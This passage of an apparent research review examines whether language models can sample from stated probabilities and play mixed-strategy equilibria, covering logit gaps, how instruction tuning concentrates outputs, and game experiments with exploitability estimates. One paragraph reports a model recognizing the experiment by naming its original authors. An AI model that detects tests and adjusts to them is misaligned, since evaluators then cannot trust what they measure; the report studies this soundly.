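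Yang and Zhang's last prompt puts a similar game in business terms, and here the model seems to fail at selection itself. The model runs a startup that must launch either a luxury or an affordable product while a large rival makes the same choice. If the two choices match, the startup earns nothing. Otherwise it earns $10 million from the luxury product or $15 million from the affordable one. If the rival only wants to keep the startup's earnings low, the startup should choose luxury with probability 0.6, which guarantees it $6 million on average.

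The models were much less likely to look for this mixture. In one published reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the $15 million would tempt the startup, that the rival would expect this and block the affordable product, and that the startup should therefore choose luxury. A rival who anticipated this reasoning would also choose luxury, leaving the startup with nothing. The models' choices showed no clear pattern across different prizes. The prompt may partly explain this, because it describes the rival as wanting to push the startup out of business but never lists the rival's payoffs. A model that did not treat the game as zero-sum would have had no definite mixture to find.

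## What the logits show, and how training changes them

If a model answers "A" in all 200 calls, the probability of "B" could be one in a hundred or one in a billion. Researchers can distinguish these cases by looking at the model's token probabilities, but not by counting its answers.

Jang and colleagues gave target distributions to gpt-4o, now an old OpenAI model, and recorded the log-probabilities of its 20 most likely tokens. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the same sum. The difference is measured in *nats*, and each extra nat multiplies the odds of one token over the other by e, about 2.72.

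| Target | Gap between the top two answers, in nats | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-30-20 | 3.75 | 7.3 |
| 50-50 between two of five options | 9.21 | none |
| 70-30 | 14.75 | 17.4 |
| 40-30-15-10-5 | over 16 | over 55 |

The last column applies the earlier formula, T = gap / ln(target odds), to the top two answers. For the 14-nat gap mentioned earlier, the formula gives 14 / ln(7/3) = 16.5, close to Jang and colleagues' figure of about 17. At the interface's maximum temperature of 2, the measured gap of 14.75 nats would shrink to about 7.4, and the less likely answer would appear about once in 1,600 calls.

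The sampled answers agree with the logits. A gap of 3.75 nats means odds of about 43 to 1, and gpt-4o gave its top answer to the 50-30-20 prompt in 98 percent of calls. The sampler therefore worked correctly, and the error was already in the probabilities it sampled from.

The model seems to have used the stated probabilities to work out which answer was "correct", instead of randomizing as intended. Its top two answers were tied before it saw the 40-30-15-10-5 target and more than 16 nats apart afterwards. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two probabilities in the 70-30 prompt, all 200 answers changed from A to B.

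### Measuring the error

To compare models, Jang and colleagues use *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. A model that always answers A when the target is 70-30 has a distance of ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, because it gives A the 30 percent of the probability that should go to B. In ordinary matching pennies, a player's exploitability is twice its total variation distance from a fair coin. Showing heads 60 percent of the time gives a distance of 0.1 and costs 0.2 pennies a round.

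### Before and after instruction tuning

A base model has been trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues compared three such pairs on five targets: an even choice among five options, a fair coin, a 70-30 choice and two uneven five-way choices. They made 200 calls for each target.

| Family | Mean error of base model | Mean error of instruction-tuned model |
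|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Always giving the most likely answer would produce a mean error of 0.54. The instruction-tuned Qwen model matches that strategy's error both on average and on each target.

The base models' scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that ignored the targets and chose evenly among the options would also have an error of about 0.20 over 200 calls. The base models did better than such a program on the 70-30 choice, with errors of 0.03 to 0.15 against 0.20. On the target with probabilities of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent, they did no better, with errors of 0.30 to 0.36 against about 0.30. Their output is more random than that of the tuned models, but only part of that randomness reflects the requested probabilities.

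Llama's error on the 70-30 choice fell from 0.15 to 0.02 after tuning, so tuning didn't make every result worse. The base and tuned models also received different prompts. Base models often fail to follow a bare instruction, so their prompts began with three worked examples, while the tuned models received the request in their usual chat format.

Further experiments make it less likely that the prompts explain the difference. OLMo-2 is a model family whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. After pretraining, the models went through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which they learned to imitate example replies. Next came *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely than rejected ones, and then reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check.

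| OLMo-2 after | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Each training stage started from the model produced by the previous one, so the figures do not show how DPO alone, for example, would have changed the base model. They also come from a single model family.

A comparison within the Qwen2.5 family suggests that additional training does not by itself raise the error. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the base model and received trillions more tokens of ordinary pretraining. Its error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned model's was 0.540.

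Jang and colleagues also scaled the tuning update directly. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplied the difference by a number α, and added the result to the base weights. An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 goes a quarter further in the same direction. The table shows the mean error for each α.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
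|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, full instruction tuning | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Every version received the same prompt with worked examples, so only the weights could have caused the change. For Qwen2.5, the error rose by 0.26, compared with 0.34 when each model had its own prompt format, so the format may account for roughly a quarter of the original difference. The probability of the most likely answer also rose, from 0.59 in the Qwen base model to 0.95 at α = 1.25. This is the best evidence that the tuning itself causes the error, but the update was tested as a whole, so the result doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

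### Digits, with the reasoning switched off

Gu and colleagues measured the same change in other models. They asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, read the logits for the first output token and rescaled them so that the values for the ten digits summed to 100 percent. The last column of the table is calculated from these percentages.

| Model | Likeliest digit | Second | Third | Distance from even |
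|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-7B-Base | 13.6% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 0.11 |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | 69.4% | 15.5% | 8.3% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 31.3% | 1.6% | 0.77 |

OLMo3-7B-Think and Qwen3-8B are reasoning models trained from the base models listed above them. The OLMo reasoning model favored 3 and then 7, while its base model slightly favored 4. Qwen3-8B's top two digits are only 0.75 nats apart, but together they take 97 percent of the probability. When there are many options, a small gap between the top two answers therefore doesn't mean that the distribution is close to uniform.

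Gu and colleagues turned off reasoning for this test because a model's reasoning may already determine the answer. Suppose the reasoning ends with "I'll say 4" a tenth of the time, and equally often with each of the other digits. The model's answers would be evenly distributed, but the logits after any one piece of reasoning would put nearly all the probability on a single digit. In the earlier notation, those logits give P(action | r), not P(action).

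When logits are read without reasoning, the model is not working in its usual way. In Ansari's *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), the smallest Qwen3 model opened a reasoning block with probability 0.99965 when given its default chat format, so it had almost no chance of starting with a bare number. Ansari had to close the reasoning block before measuring anything, so the results may not apply to the model as people normally use it.

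### Exact probabilities for whole numbers

A number can take several tokens, so a single set of logits does not always give its probability. For each number, Ansari multiplied together the probabilities of its tokens and the probability that the model would stop there. Without that last factor, the probability of "1" would include cases where the model went on to write "17". Ansari then added the results for the number with and without a leading space.

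Reading the logits gives a nearly complete distribution with no sampling error. Ansari used this method to compare 15 base models with their tuned versions on a request for a random number from 1 to 30. Tuning increased the distance from an even distribution in all 15 pairs. The smallest increase was from 0.145 to 0.260. The largest, in a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, was from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned model assigned 17 a probability of more than 99.9 percent.

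The sampling settings caused little of the unevenness. At temperature 1, lowering top-p from 1 to 0.95 typically moved the distribution only 0.035 further from even.

None of the models in these comparisons of base and tuned versions had more than 8 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues also tested newer commercial models, but only by counting their answers, and the results varied widely between models. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and the most common, 73, made up only 11 percent of its answers. People outside the companies can't measure how tuning changed these models because they don't have access to the base versions.

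### Possible causes

Models can learn to sample from a requested distribution, so their architecture does not force them to concentrate on one answer. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to draw numbers from stated distributions. On kinds of distribution absent from the training data, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four. They argue that ordinary training does not reward matching a requested distribution, because pretraining rewards predicting text and later stages reward good replies. This would explain why models sample badly, but not why the later stages make them worse at it.

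Ansari's results suggest that tuning exaggerates some of the base model's biases but also introduces new ones. Base models chose the lowest and highest numbers only 30 to 60 percent as often, on average, as the numbers in between, and tuned models almost never chose them. But only the tuned models avoided round numbers, and the favorite number changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. For example, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B favored 17, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993. Some of these changes could come from the different prompts, but if tuning only exaggerated existing biases, more of the favorites would have stayed the same.

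Models might instead learn typical answers from the examples they imitate. Ansari cites surveys in which 28 percent of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. Tuned models were also most likely to answer 7 in 28 of 33 tests that used the range from 1 to 10. But a model that matched the survey responses would output 7 about 28 percent of the time, whereas gpt-4o did so in 97 percent of Jang and colleagues' calls. Imitation could therefore explain why models favor 7 better than why they output it so often.

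Imitating other models could make a model's output more concentrated if those models already repeat themselves. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same training stages with different data, measuring how much 16 replies to the same prompt varied in meaning. After supervised fine-tuning on the output of two teacher models, the first version had lost 62 percent of the base model's variety. The second, trained on a broader set of sources, had lost 38 percent, even though its training began from the first version. Switching off the reasoning did not restore the variety. The tests used tasks such as summarization and mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about random choices.

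Preference training could have a similar effect if raters tend to prefer familiar text. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) offers this as a hypothesis about DPO. The hypothesis is consistent with the rise in error at OLMo-2's DPO stage, but so are other explanations.

Reinforcement learning can also concentrate the probabilities, even if several answers earn the same reward. In its simplest form, the average push on an answer's logit is

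probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, wrong answers share the other 0.4, and only correct answers earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.6, which a correct answer beats by 0.4, so the pushes are 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The more common answer pulls further ahead because the model samples it more often. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that, in an idealized model, the correct answer that starts out ahead ends up with all the probability, even though any mixture of correct answers would earn the same reward.

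Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Two answers with equal rewards would keep the ratio they had in the base model, including any bias. But if β is 0.02 and one answer earns just 0.1 more, its odds against the other are multiplied by e⁵, or about 148. Training may also fail to reach this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports simulations with eight tiny models and a β of 0.02. They ended at an average total variation distance of 0.70 from the target distribution, although models of the same type could have come within 0.36.

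Reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the main cause in the models tested so far. About 85 percent of the rise in OLMo-2's error came before that stage. Mistral's tuned model did much worse than its base model even though, according to public descriptions, it had no reinforcement learning from human feedback. Karouzos and colleagues found that versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept an average of 93 percent of the base model's variety.

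The theory still matters for agents that learn from payoffs. At a mixed equilibrium, every action in the mixture has the same expected payoff, just as every correct answer earns the same reward. An agent trained against a fixed equilibrium strategy would therefore have no incentive to keep its own probabilities at the equilibrium values, and training could move them away from those values.

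## Experiments in one-shot games

In a game, the distribution to sample from isn't stated, so even a model that could sample perfectly from any stated distribution would first have to work out the equilibrium mixture from the payoffs.

### Knowing the equilibrium without playing it

Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, tested Mistral v0.3, a small, older open-weight model. When Silva asked for the equilibrium of matching pennies, the model correctly answered that each player should choose heads half the time. When Silva asked it to play, using 1,000 different seeds, it chose heads 77.9 percent of the time. Telling it to play according to the equilibrium raised the figure to 81.6 percent. In rock-paper-scissors it never chose paper, and with the same added instruction it chose scissors 74.6 percent of the time.

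Silva also asked the model to make its choice in Python. The model wrote a line that picks heads or tails with equal probability, which would play the game correctly if someone ran it. Silva then raised the opponent's payoff for both players showing heads from 1 point to 7. The model should then have shown heads with probability 1/5, but it wrote another fair coin toss.

An opponent who always showed heads would earn an average of 3 points a round against that coin, compared with 0.6 at equilibrium. The model would lose nothing, because a fair coin breaks even in this game whatever the opponent does. The same mistake could lose the model money in a version of rock-paper-scissors where paper beats rock for $2 instead of $1. The equilibrium there is to play scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each. The model's code chose evenly among the three, so an opponent who always played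 paper would win an average of about 33 cents a round.

Running code therefore fixed the implementation but not the selection. The evidence for the selection error is limited because Silva prints only one program for each changed game. Still, the error suggests that success in the standard games came from memory, since textbooks give their equilibria.

An even split is also weak evidence that a model is mixing. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that larger models came close to a 50-50 split in repeated matching pennies by alternating, which left their moves predictable.

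### A game with one adjustable prize

The lopsided game from the beginning of this report avoids both problems, because its equilibrium is uneven for one player and depends on a prize that the experimenter can change. It comes from Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, who looked for games that people play much as theory predicts until a change in the payoffs makes them stop. Foster gave it to six language models. With a base prize of $100 and the multiplier k set to 8, the payoffs are:

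| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $800, Column $100 | Row $100, Column $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $100, Column $200 | Row $200, Column $100 |

Only the $800 prize depends on k. Each player's mixture depends on the other's prizes, so Row should play Top half the time at every k, and Column should play Left with probability 1/k. A model that chooses based only on its own prizes will play Top too often as Row. A model that always randomizes 50/50 will be right as Row but wrong as Column once k is above 2.

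Three of the models have open weights: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The other three are commercial: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The open-weight models played both with and without reasoning, and the commercial models played only with reasoning.

The prompt describes a single simultaneous choice against "another participant" and lists what both players earn in each case. It doesn't mention randomizing or include an instruction to earn as much as possible, and no money changes hands. The actions are labeled with letters instead of names. Because a model may favor a particular letter or whichever option comes first, Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, covering three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning each pair to the actions, and both orders of listing the actions.

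Each open-weight model answered every version 40 times and each commercial model 10 times, always in a new conversation. Foster repeated this with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. Across the three prizes, each open-weight model gave 1,440 replies for each role and value of k, and each commercial model gave 360.

### Choices after reasoning

The table shows how often each model chose Top as Row and Left as Column after reasoning, in percent.

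| | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At k = 8, every model playing as Row chose Top, the action with the large prize, in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. Foster notes that 96 percent of Goeree and Holt's human subjects did the same.

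The models' resemblance to people may be superficial. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, use a quantal response equilibrium to explain how people play such games. In their account, players make mistakes but respond to incentives, and they also dislike risk. The models' behavior depended heavily on whether they reasoned. When they answered immediately at k = 8, Gemma 4 still chose Top 97 percent of the time, but Qwen3.8 chose it only 65 percent of the time and Nemotron 55 percent.

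Whether playing Top hurts Row depends on who plays Column. Top earns Row more than Bottom whenever Column plays Left with probability above 1/k, which is 12.5 percent at k = 8. Against Gemma 4's own play as Column, Top would earn Row about 2.03 base prizes and Bottom 1.85, while against Gemini as Column, Top would earn 1 and Bottom 2. These matches are hypothetical because Foster did not pair the replies with each other, but they show that always playing Top can be the better choice while the opponent is also making mistakes. Top stops being better once Column notices and always plays Right.

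### Averages that hide fixed choices

Without reasoning, at k = 4 and a base prize of $100, Gemma 4 chose Top as Row in exactly 50 percent of its replies, which is the equilibrium rate, but it wasn't mixing. It chose Top in all 240 replies to prompts that listed Top first and in none of the 240 replies to prompts that listed it second.

After reasoning at k = 2, the models again nearly always picked the first action listed. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its Row replies, Qwen3.8 in 1,432 and Nemotron in 1,438. Each commercial model did so in at least 348 of 360. The models' average shares of Top were all close to one half only because half of the prompts listed Top first. At k = 2 the average would have been near one half whatever the models did, because swapping both players' actions leaves the game unchanged and Foster's 12 versions form matching pairs.

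The letter used to label an action also affected how often the models chose it when they answered immediately. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labeled J than when it was labeled F.

To avoid relying on averages, Foster calculated how often two replies to the same prompt choose the same action. If each reply chooses an action with probability p, two replies agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². In equilibrium, the probability of agreement is one half for Row. When the models reasoned before playing Row at k = 8, their replies agreed 90 to 99 percent of the time. A company that sent two copies of such a model to two negotiations with the same prompt would nearly always get the same move from both.

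Gemma 4 and Haiku look much better as Column. At k = 8, two replies to the same prompt agreed 75 percent of the time for Gemma 4 and 73 percent for Haiku, compared with 78 percent at equilibrium. Neither listing order nor letters made a clear difference. Sampling noise alone produced something close to an equilibrium mixture here.

The models' closeness to equilibrium at k = 8 was probably a coincidence. As k rises from 4 to 8, Column's equilibrium probability of Left halves from 25 to 12.5 percent, but Gemma 4's share of Left fell only from 16.2 to 14.7 percent, and Haiku's from 19.4 to 16.7 percent. Because the shares hardly changed while the equilibrium probability fell past them, the two were bound to be close at some value of k. Even at k = 8, statistical tests rejected the equilibrium probability for both models, although the differences were only 2.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and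 4.2 for Haiku.

### From a correct mixture to a single action

The models usually computed the equilibrium correctly. Of the 68 replies that Foster read closely, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 16 from Gemma 4 did so. All 20 of Haiku's Column replies worked out an equilibrium mixture, although two wrongly gave its own probability as one half and one left the answer incomplete. The models did not randomize in any of these 48 replies, and they gave different arguments for getting from a mixture to one letter.

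As Row, Gemma 4 often judged that Column would play Left with a probability above the threshold of 1/k. Qwen3.8 usually treated Left and Right as equally likely, which makes Top worth 4.5 base prizes at k = 8 and Bottom only 1.5. It also compared regrets, meaning how far each action could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, which is at most 1 base prize for Top and 7 for Bottom.

When models playing Column chose Right, their responses often cited its larger probability in the equilibrium mixture. This treats the mixture as a ranking and selects the most probable action, which is the same mistake as answering "1" every time when the instructions call for 70 percent ones.

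Gemma 4's reasoning for choosing Left was stranger. It assumed that Row would respond perfectly to either action, as if Row could see Column's choice first. Column then earns one base prize either way, because Row will match Column's action. Gemma 4 broke this tie by adding up both players' earnings, which at k = 8 total 9 base prizes for Left and only 3 for Right. Haiku also broke ties by joint earnings when it chose Left.

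So the noise in these two models' play as Column came from which of two arguments the model happened to write. Neither argument would make the model choose Left exactly one time in k.

Gemini's reasoning was inconsistent between its two roles. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the large prize, and always played Right. If it had expected Column to play Right when it was Row, it would have chosen Bottom. Foster compares this to *level-k* models of human thinking, in which a level-1 player assumes the opponent chooses at random and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player. Gemini behaved like a level-1 player as Row and a level-2 player as Column.

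Gemini also seems to have recognized the experiment. At the $100 base prize, it named Goeree or Holt in 42 percent of its Row replies at k = 4 and 27 percent at k = 8, counting mentions in either the reply or its reasoning summary. It is hard to know which way this shifted its choices, because the original study reports both the equilibrium and people's failure to play it.

As with Yang and Zhang's game prompts, a model that picks one action in a one-time game has not disobeyed the instructions, which is a partial defense of the models. Foster also gave the same models a test with stated probabilities, where failure would be harder to defend this way.

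### The temperature sweep

Foster varied the temperature only for the open-weight models and only when they answered immediately. The settings ranged from 0.25 to the highest temperature at which each model still gave enough valid answers.

Higher temperatures made the models' replies to the same prompt less predictable. Foster counted how many of the 216 game prompts got the same action in at least 95 percent of replies. For Qwen3.8, the count fell from 122 at the lowest temperature to 2 at the highest. For Nemotron, it fell from 75 to 0, but for Gemma 4 it fell only from 201 to 152.

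The extra variety moved choices toward an even split, which is the correct mix for Row. Qwen3.8's share of Top at k = 8 fell from 76.7 to 65.1 percent, but Gemma 4's stayed above 96 percent.

For Column at k = 8, the target Left share is one eighth, so a higher temperature that pushes choices toward one half does not produce the right mix. Gemma 4 moved slightly further from the target as temperature rose. Qwen3.8 and Nemotron started further away, with Left shares of 57 and 59 percent, and the higher temperature lowered both only to 54 percent.

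### Following stated odds

In the second task, Foster removes the opponent and the prizes and tells the model to choose one letter (the "named" letter) with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π. Foster used nine values of π, from 1/100 to 99/100, and again used 12 versions of each prompt.

After reasoning, the models nearly always chose the likelier letter. Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 did so in all 3,840 of their replies with unequal probabilities, and Haiku and Gemini in all 960 of theirs. Luna chose the less likely letter 6 times in 960, and Nemotron 46 times in 3,840. The average error over the nine targets ranged from 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. A program that always picked the likelier letter, and picked each letter exactly half the time when the target was one half, would have an average error of 15.4 points.

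Reasoning increased Qwen3.8's error from 9.1 points to 18.4. When it answered immediately, it chose the less likely letter about 15 percent of the time; following the instructions would have produced 17 percent. Gemma 4 did no better without reasoning than with it, and chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers across six temperatures. When Nemotron answered immediately, it favored whichever letter the instruction named, choosing it 56 percent of the time even when the stated probability was 1 percent.

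The reasoning itself was often about randomness. A keyword search found that 88 percent of Nemotron's replies said it could not produce a random outcome, and 82 percent described the result of an imaginary draw. Gemma 4 described an imaginary result in about 65 percent of its replies, yet never once ended up with the less likely letter. Either its imaginary dice always landed on the favored side or it ignored them. (A keyword search shows only what a reply mentions, so it can't tell these apart.)

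In another version of the task, the models made ten decisions in a row and could see their earlier choices. At π = 1/2, this brought five of the six models to choosing the named letter 49 to 55 percent of the time. Luna's share fell from 94 to 55 percent. But the five models did this by switching letters on 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, so in ordinary matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a switch would win at least 0.6 pennies a round on average.

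Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, whereas independent fair draws would do so in about 12. When π was 1/3, it chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, again compared with about 12 for independent draws. It almost never chose the less likely letter first, so an opponent could almost always predict its first move. At unequal probabilities, the commercial models and Nemotron mostly repeated the more likely letter and so missed even the target proportions.

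### A random number on request

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The prompt explains that the model may ask for up to four numbers, and that the model decides whether to ask, how to use them and which letter to choose. The tool returns no advice about probabilities.

With stated probabilities, this solved the problem almost completely. The models requested a number in all or nearly all decisions and usually chose the named letter if the number was below π. In most of the remaining decisions, they chose it if the number was above 1 − π, which gives the same probability. The average error fell to between 2.1 and 3.0 points for the commercial models, where chance alone would produce about 2.5, and to between 0.9 and 1.4 points for the open-weight models, where chance would produce about 1.3. At unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 now chose the less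 likely letter 663 times in 3,840, compared with an average of 666 for perfect sampling.

The results were much more uneven in the game, where nobody states the probabilities. The table shows, in percent, how often each model requested a number and what it chose at k = 8.

| | Requests at k = 2 | Requests at k = 8 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | | | 50 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 99 | 55.0 | 10.6 |
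| Nemotron | 97 | 93 | 52.8 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99 | 85 | 58.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3.8 | 96 | 56 | 73.7 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 38 | 78.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 98 | 2 | 99.0 | 9.0 |

Haiku came close to the equilibrium in both roles. Its error averaged 2.2 points over the six combinations of role and k, while a perfect player would average about 1.9 by chance. Evidently Haiku could already choose good probabilities and lacked only a way to sample from them.

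Gemma 4 did the opposite, asking for a number in nearly every decision at k = 2, where neither action looks better, and almost never at k = 8, where Top looks attractive. It seems to have used the tool to break ties rather than to protect against an opponent, since the reason the equilibrium requires randomizing applies equally at both values of k. Gemini and Qwen3.8 did the same to a lesser degree.

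Nemotron made a third kind of error. It requested numbers in nearly all of its decisions but still played Left far too often as Column, so its error was mostly in selection. It played Left about as often as a player who tossed a fair coin in half of the rounds and used the correct one-eighth probability in the rest, which would produce Left about 31 percent of the time.

The loss of earlier reasoning might have contributed. The open-weight models receive the random number in a new message, and the chat formats of Gemma 4 and Nemotron delete the reasoning that came before it. This does little harm in the task with stated probabilities, because the target is still in the prompt. In the game, a model that worked out its mixture in the deleted reasoning has to work it out again after seeing the number, and can then settle on a rule that favors the action it is biased toward. Qwen3.8 and the commercial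 models keep their earlier reasoning.

Foster warns against attributing too much to the number itself. The prompt with the tool also contains a paragraph about random draws, which may have led some models to randomize. And because the models chose when to use the tool, decisions with a draw may differ in other ways from those without one.

### What an opponent could earn

Foster calculated what an opponent could earn by studying a model's past replies to the same prompt, because frequencies alone don't show how much the model would lose from these errors. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all values of k.

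| | Gain without the tool | Gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 56.2 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1 | 11.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 |

Haiku's negative figure comes from chance. Foster scored the opponent's action on fresh replies, so an opponent who has learned nothing useful can score slightly below the equilibrium payoff. The gains against Haiku and Luna with the tool were not clearly different from zero, but the other four were.

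Nemotron was the easiest to exploit without the tool because its choices as Column followed the listing order. An opponent who knew the order could predict when Nemotron would play Left and, at k = 8, win eight times the base prize. With the tool, most of what an opponent could still gain also came from Nemotron's play as Column at k = 8. Nemotron played Left 30.6 percent of the time there, so a Row player who always chose Top would earn about 3.1 base prizes a round, compared with 1.875 at equilibrium.

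The tool raised Gemma 4's average frequency error slightly, from 18.5 to 19.1 points, but cut the opponent's gain by more than half. Its play at k = 2 probably explains this. Without the tool, its average share there was already one half, so the frequency error was zero even though anyone who knew the listing order could predict its choice. Drawing numbers with the tool removed this predictability without changing the average share.

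These gains are for an opponent who has seen replies to exactly the same prompt, including the letters and their order. Opponents outside a laboratory would often know less. Foster also calculated the opponent's play afterwards, rather than testing a player who learns and adapts during a match, and settled on this analysis only after reading the replies.

### Offering a finished random move

With Foster's tool, the model must decide how to turn a random number into a move. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, made the task easier by offering the model a random move that already has the right distribution, so the experiment tests only whether the model will play it.

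The game comes from an ancient Chinese story about the general Tian Ji and his horse races. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both players secretly pick a horse they have not used yet. The player with the faster horse earns a point, or each player earns half a point if the speeds are equal. The player with more points wins the tournament.

In one equilibrium, both players pick uniformly at random among their remaining horses. When one player does this, each of the opponent's horses meets a random rival, so the opponent does equally well with any order. Yang checked this numerically. The equilibrium is easy to play but less obvious than in rock-paper-scissors, because the story suggests plans such as sacrificing a slow horse to waste the opponent's fast one.

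At the start of every round, the program privately gave each model a random pick from its remaining horses and explained that it could use the pick if it wanted to randomize. Five older models, from 2025 or earlier, played ten tournaments against each other and against themselves. Yang repeated the tournaments with three prompts. One included the story and encouraged the model to win cleverly, another gave only the rules, and the third stated that choosing evenly at random is the equilibrium.

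According to Yang, the weaker models ignored the random move whichever prompt they received. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro never stopped sending out its fastest horse early. The stronger models, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, often followed the random move when the prompt revealed the equilibrium and their opponent was also strong. Against weak opponents, they preferred to exploit their opponents' habits, which is reasonable as long as the opponent doesn't respond. With the story prompt, o4-mini at first guessed correctly that random play was the equilibrium, but reasoned its way to a different conclusion in later rounds.

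The numbers behind these conclusions are weak. Two equally good players would typically finish ten tournaments about three wins apart by chance, so many of the differences in wins may mean little. Yang's measure of randomizing also has a serious gap. It compares two hypotheses about how the model picks a horse when n are left:

- The model wants to randomize. It plays the suggested horse with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks evenly among all n.
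- The model ignores the suggestion, so it matches the suggested horse only by chance, with probability 1/n.

Each round adds to the score the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With seven horses left, playing the suggested horse adds about 1.5, and playing any other subtracts about 0.9. With two left, a match adds about 0.5, but a mismatch still subtracts 0.9. Yang assumed the figure of 0.6 rather than measuring it from the models.

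A model that randomized perfectly by some other means would match the suggested move only by chance, so on average it would score no better than one that followed a fixed plan. A high score is also ambiguous. With the third prompt, the model has just read that random play is the equilibrium and has been given a random move, so playing that move may show only that it can follow a hint.

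## Experiments with opponents that predict the model

Foster used saved replies to calculate the opponent's gains after the models had finished playing. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), which examines how well language models forecast an opponent's moves, distinguishes tests on a fixed record from live play. In live play, each action the model takes affects what the opponent learns and what both players see in the next round, whereas a better forecast on a fixed record can't change any later moves.

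A fixed record of the model's moves is enough when every reply comes from a new conversation, because the model never sees the opponent's moves. In a match of many rounds, the model might react to losing, and testing whether it does requires a live opponent.

### A program that reads the probabilities

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see the model's probability for every possible next token, which most real opponents could not. Before each round, the model received a short description of the game and the results so far. The program ran the same prompt, added up the probabilities of the tokens that stood for the same move, and played whatever beats the most likely move. For example, if the tokens for "rock" added up to 90 percent, it played paper.

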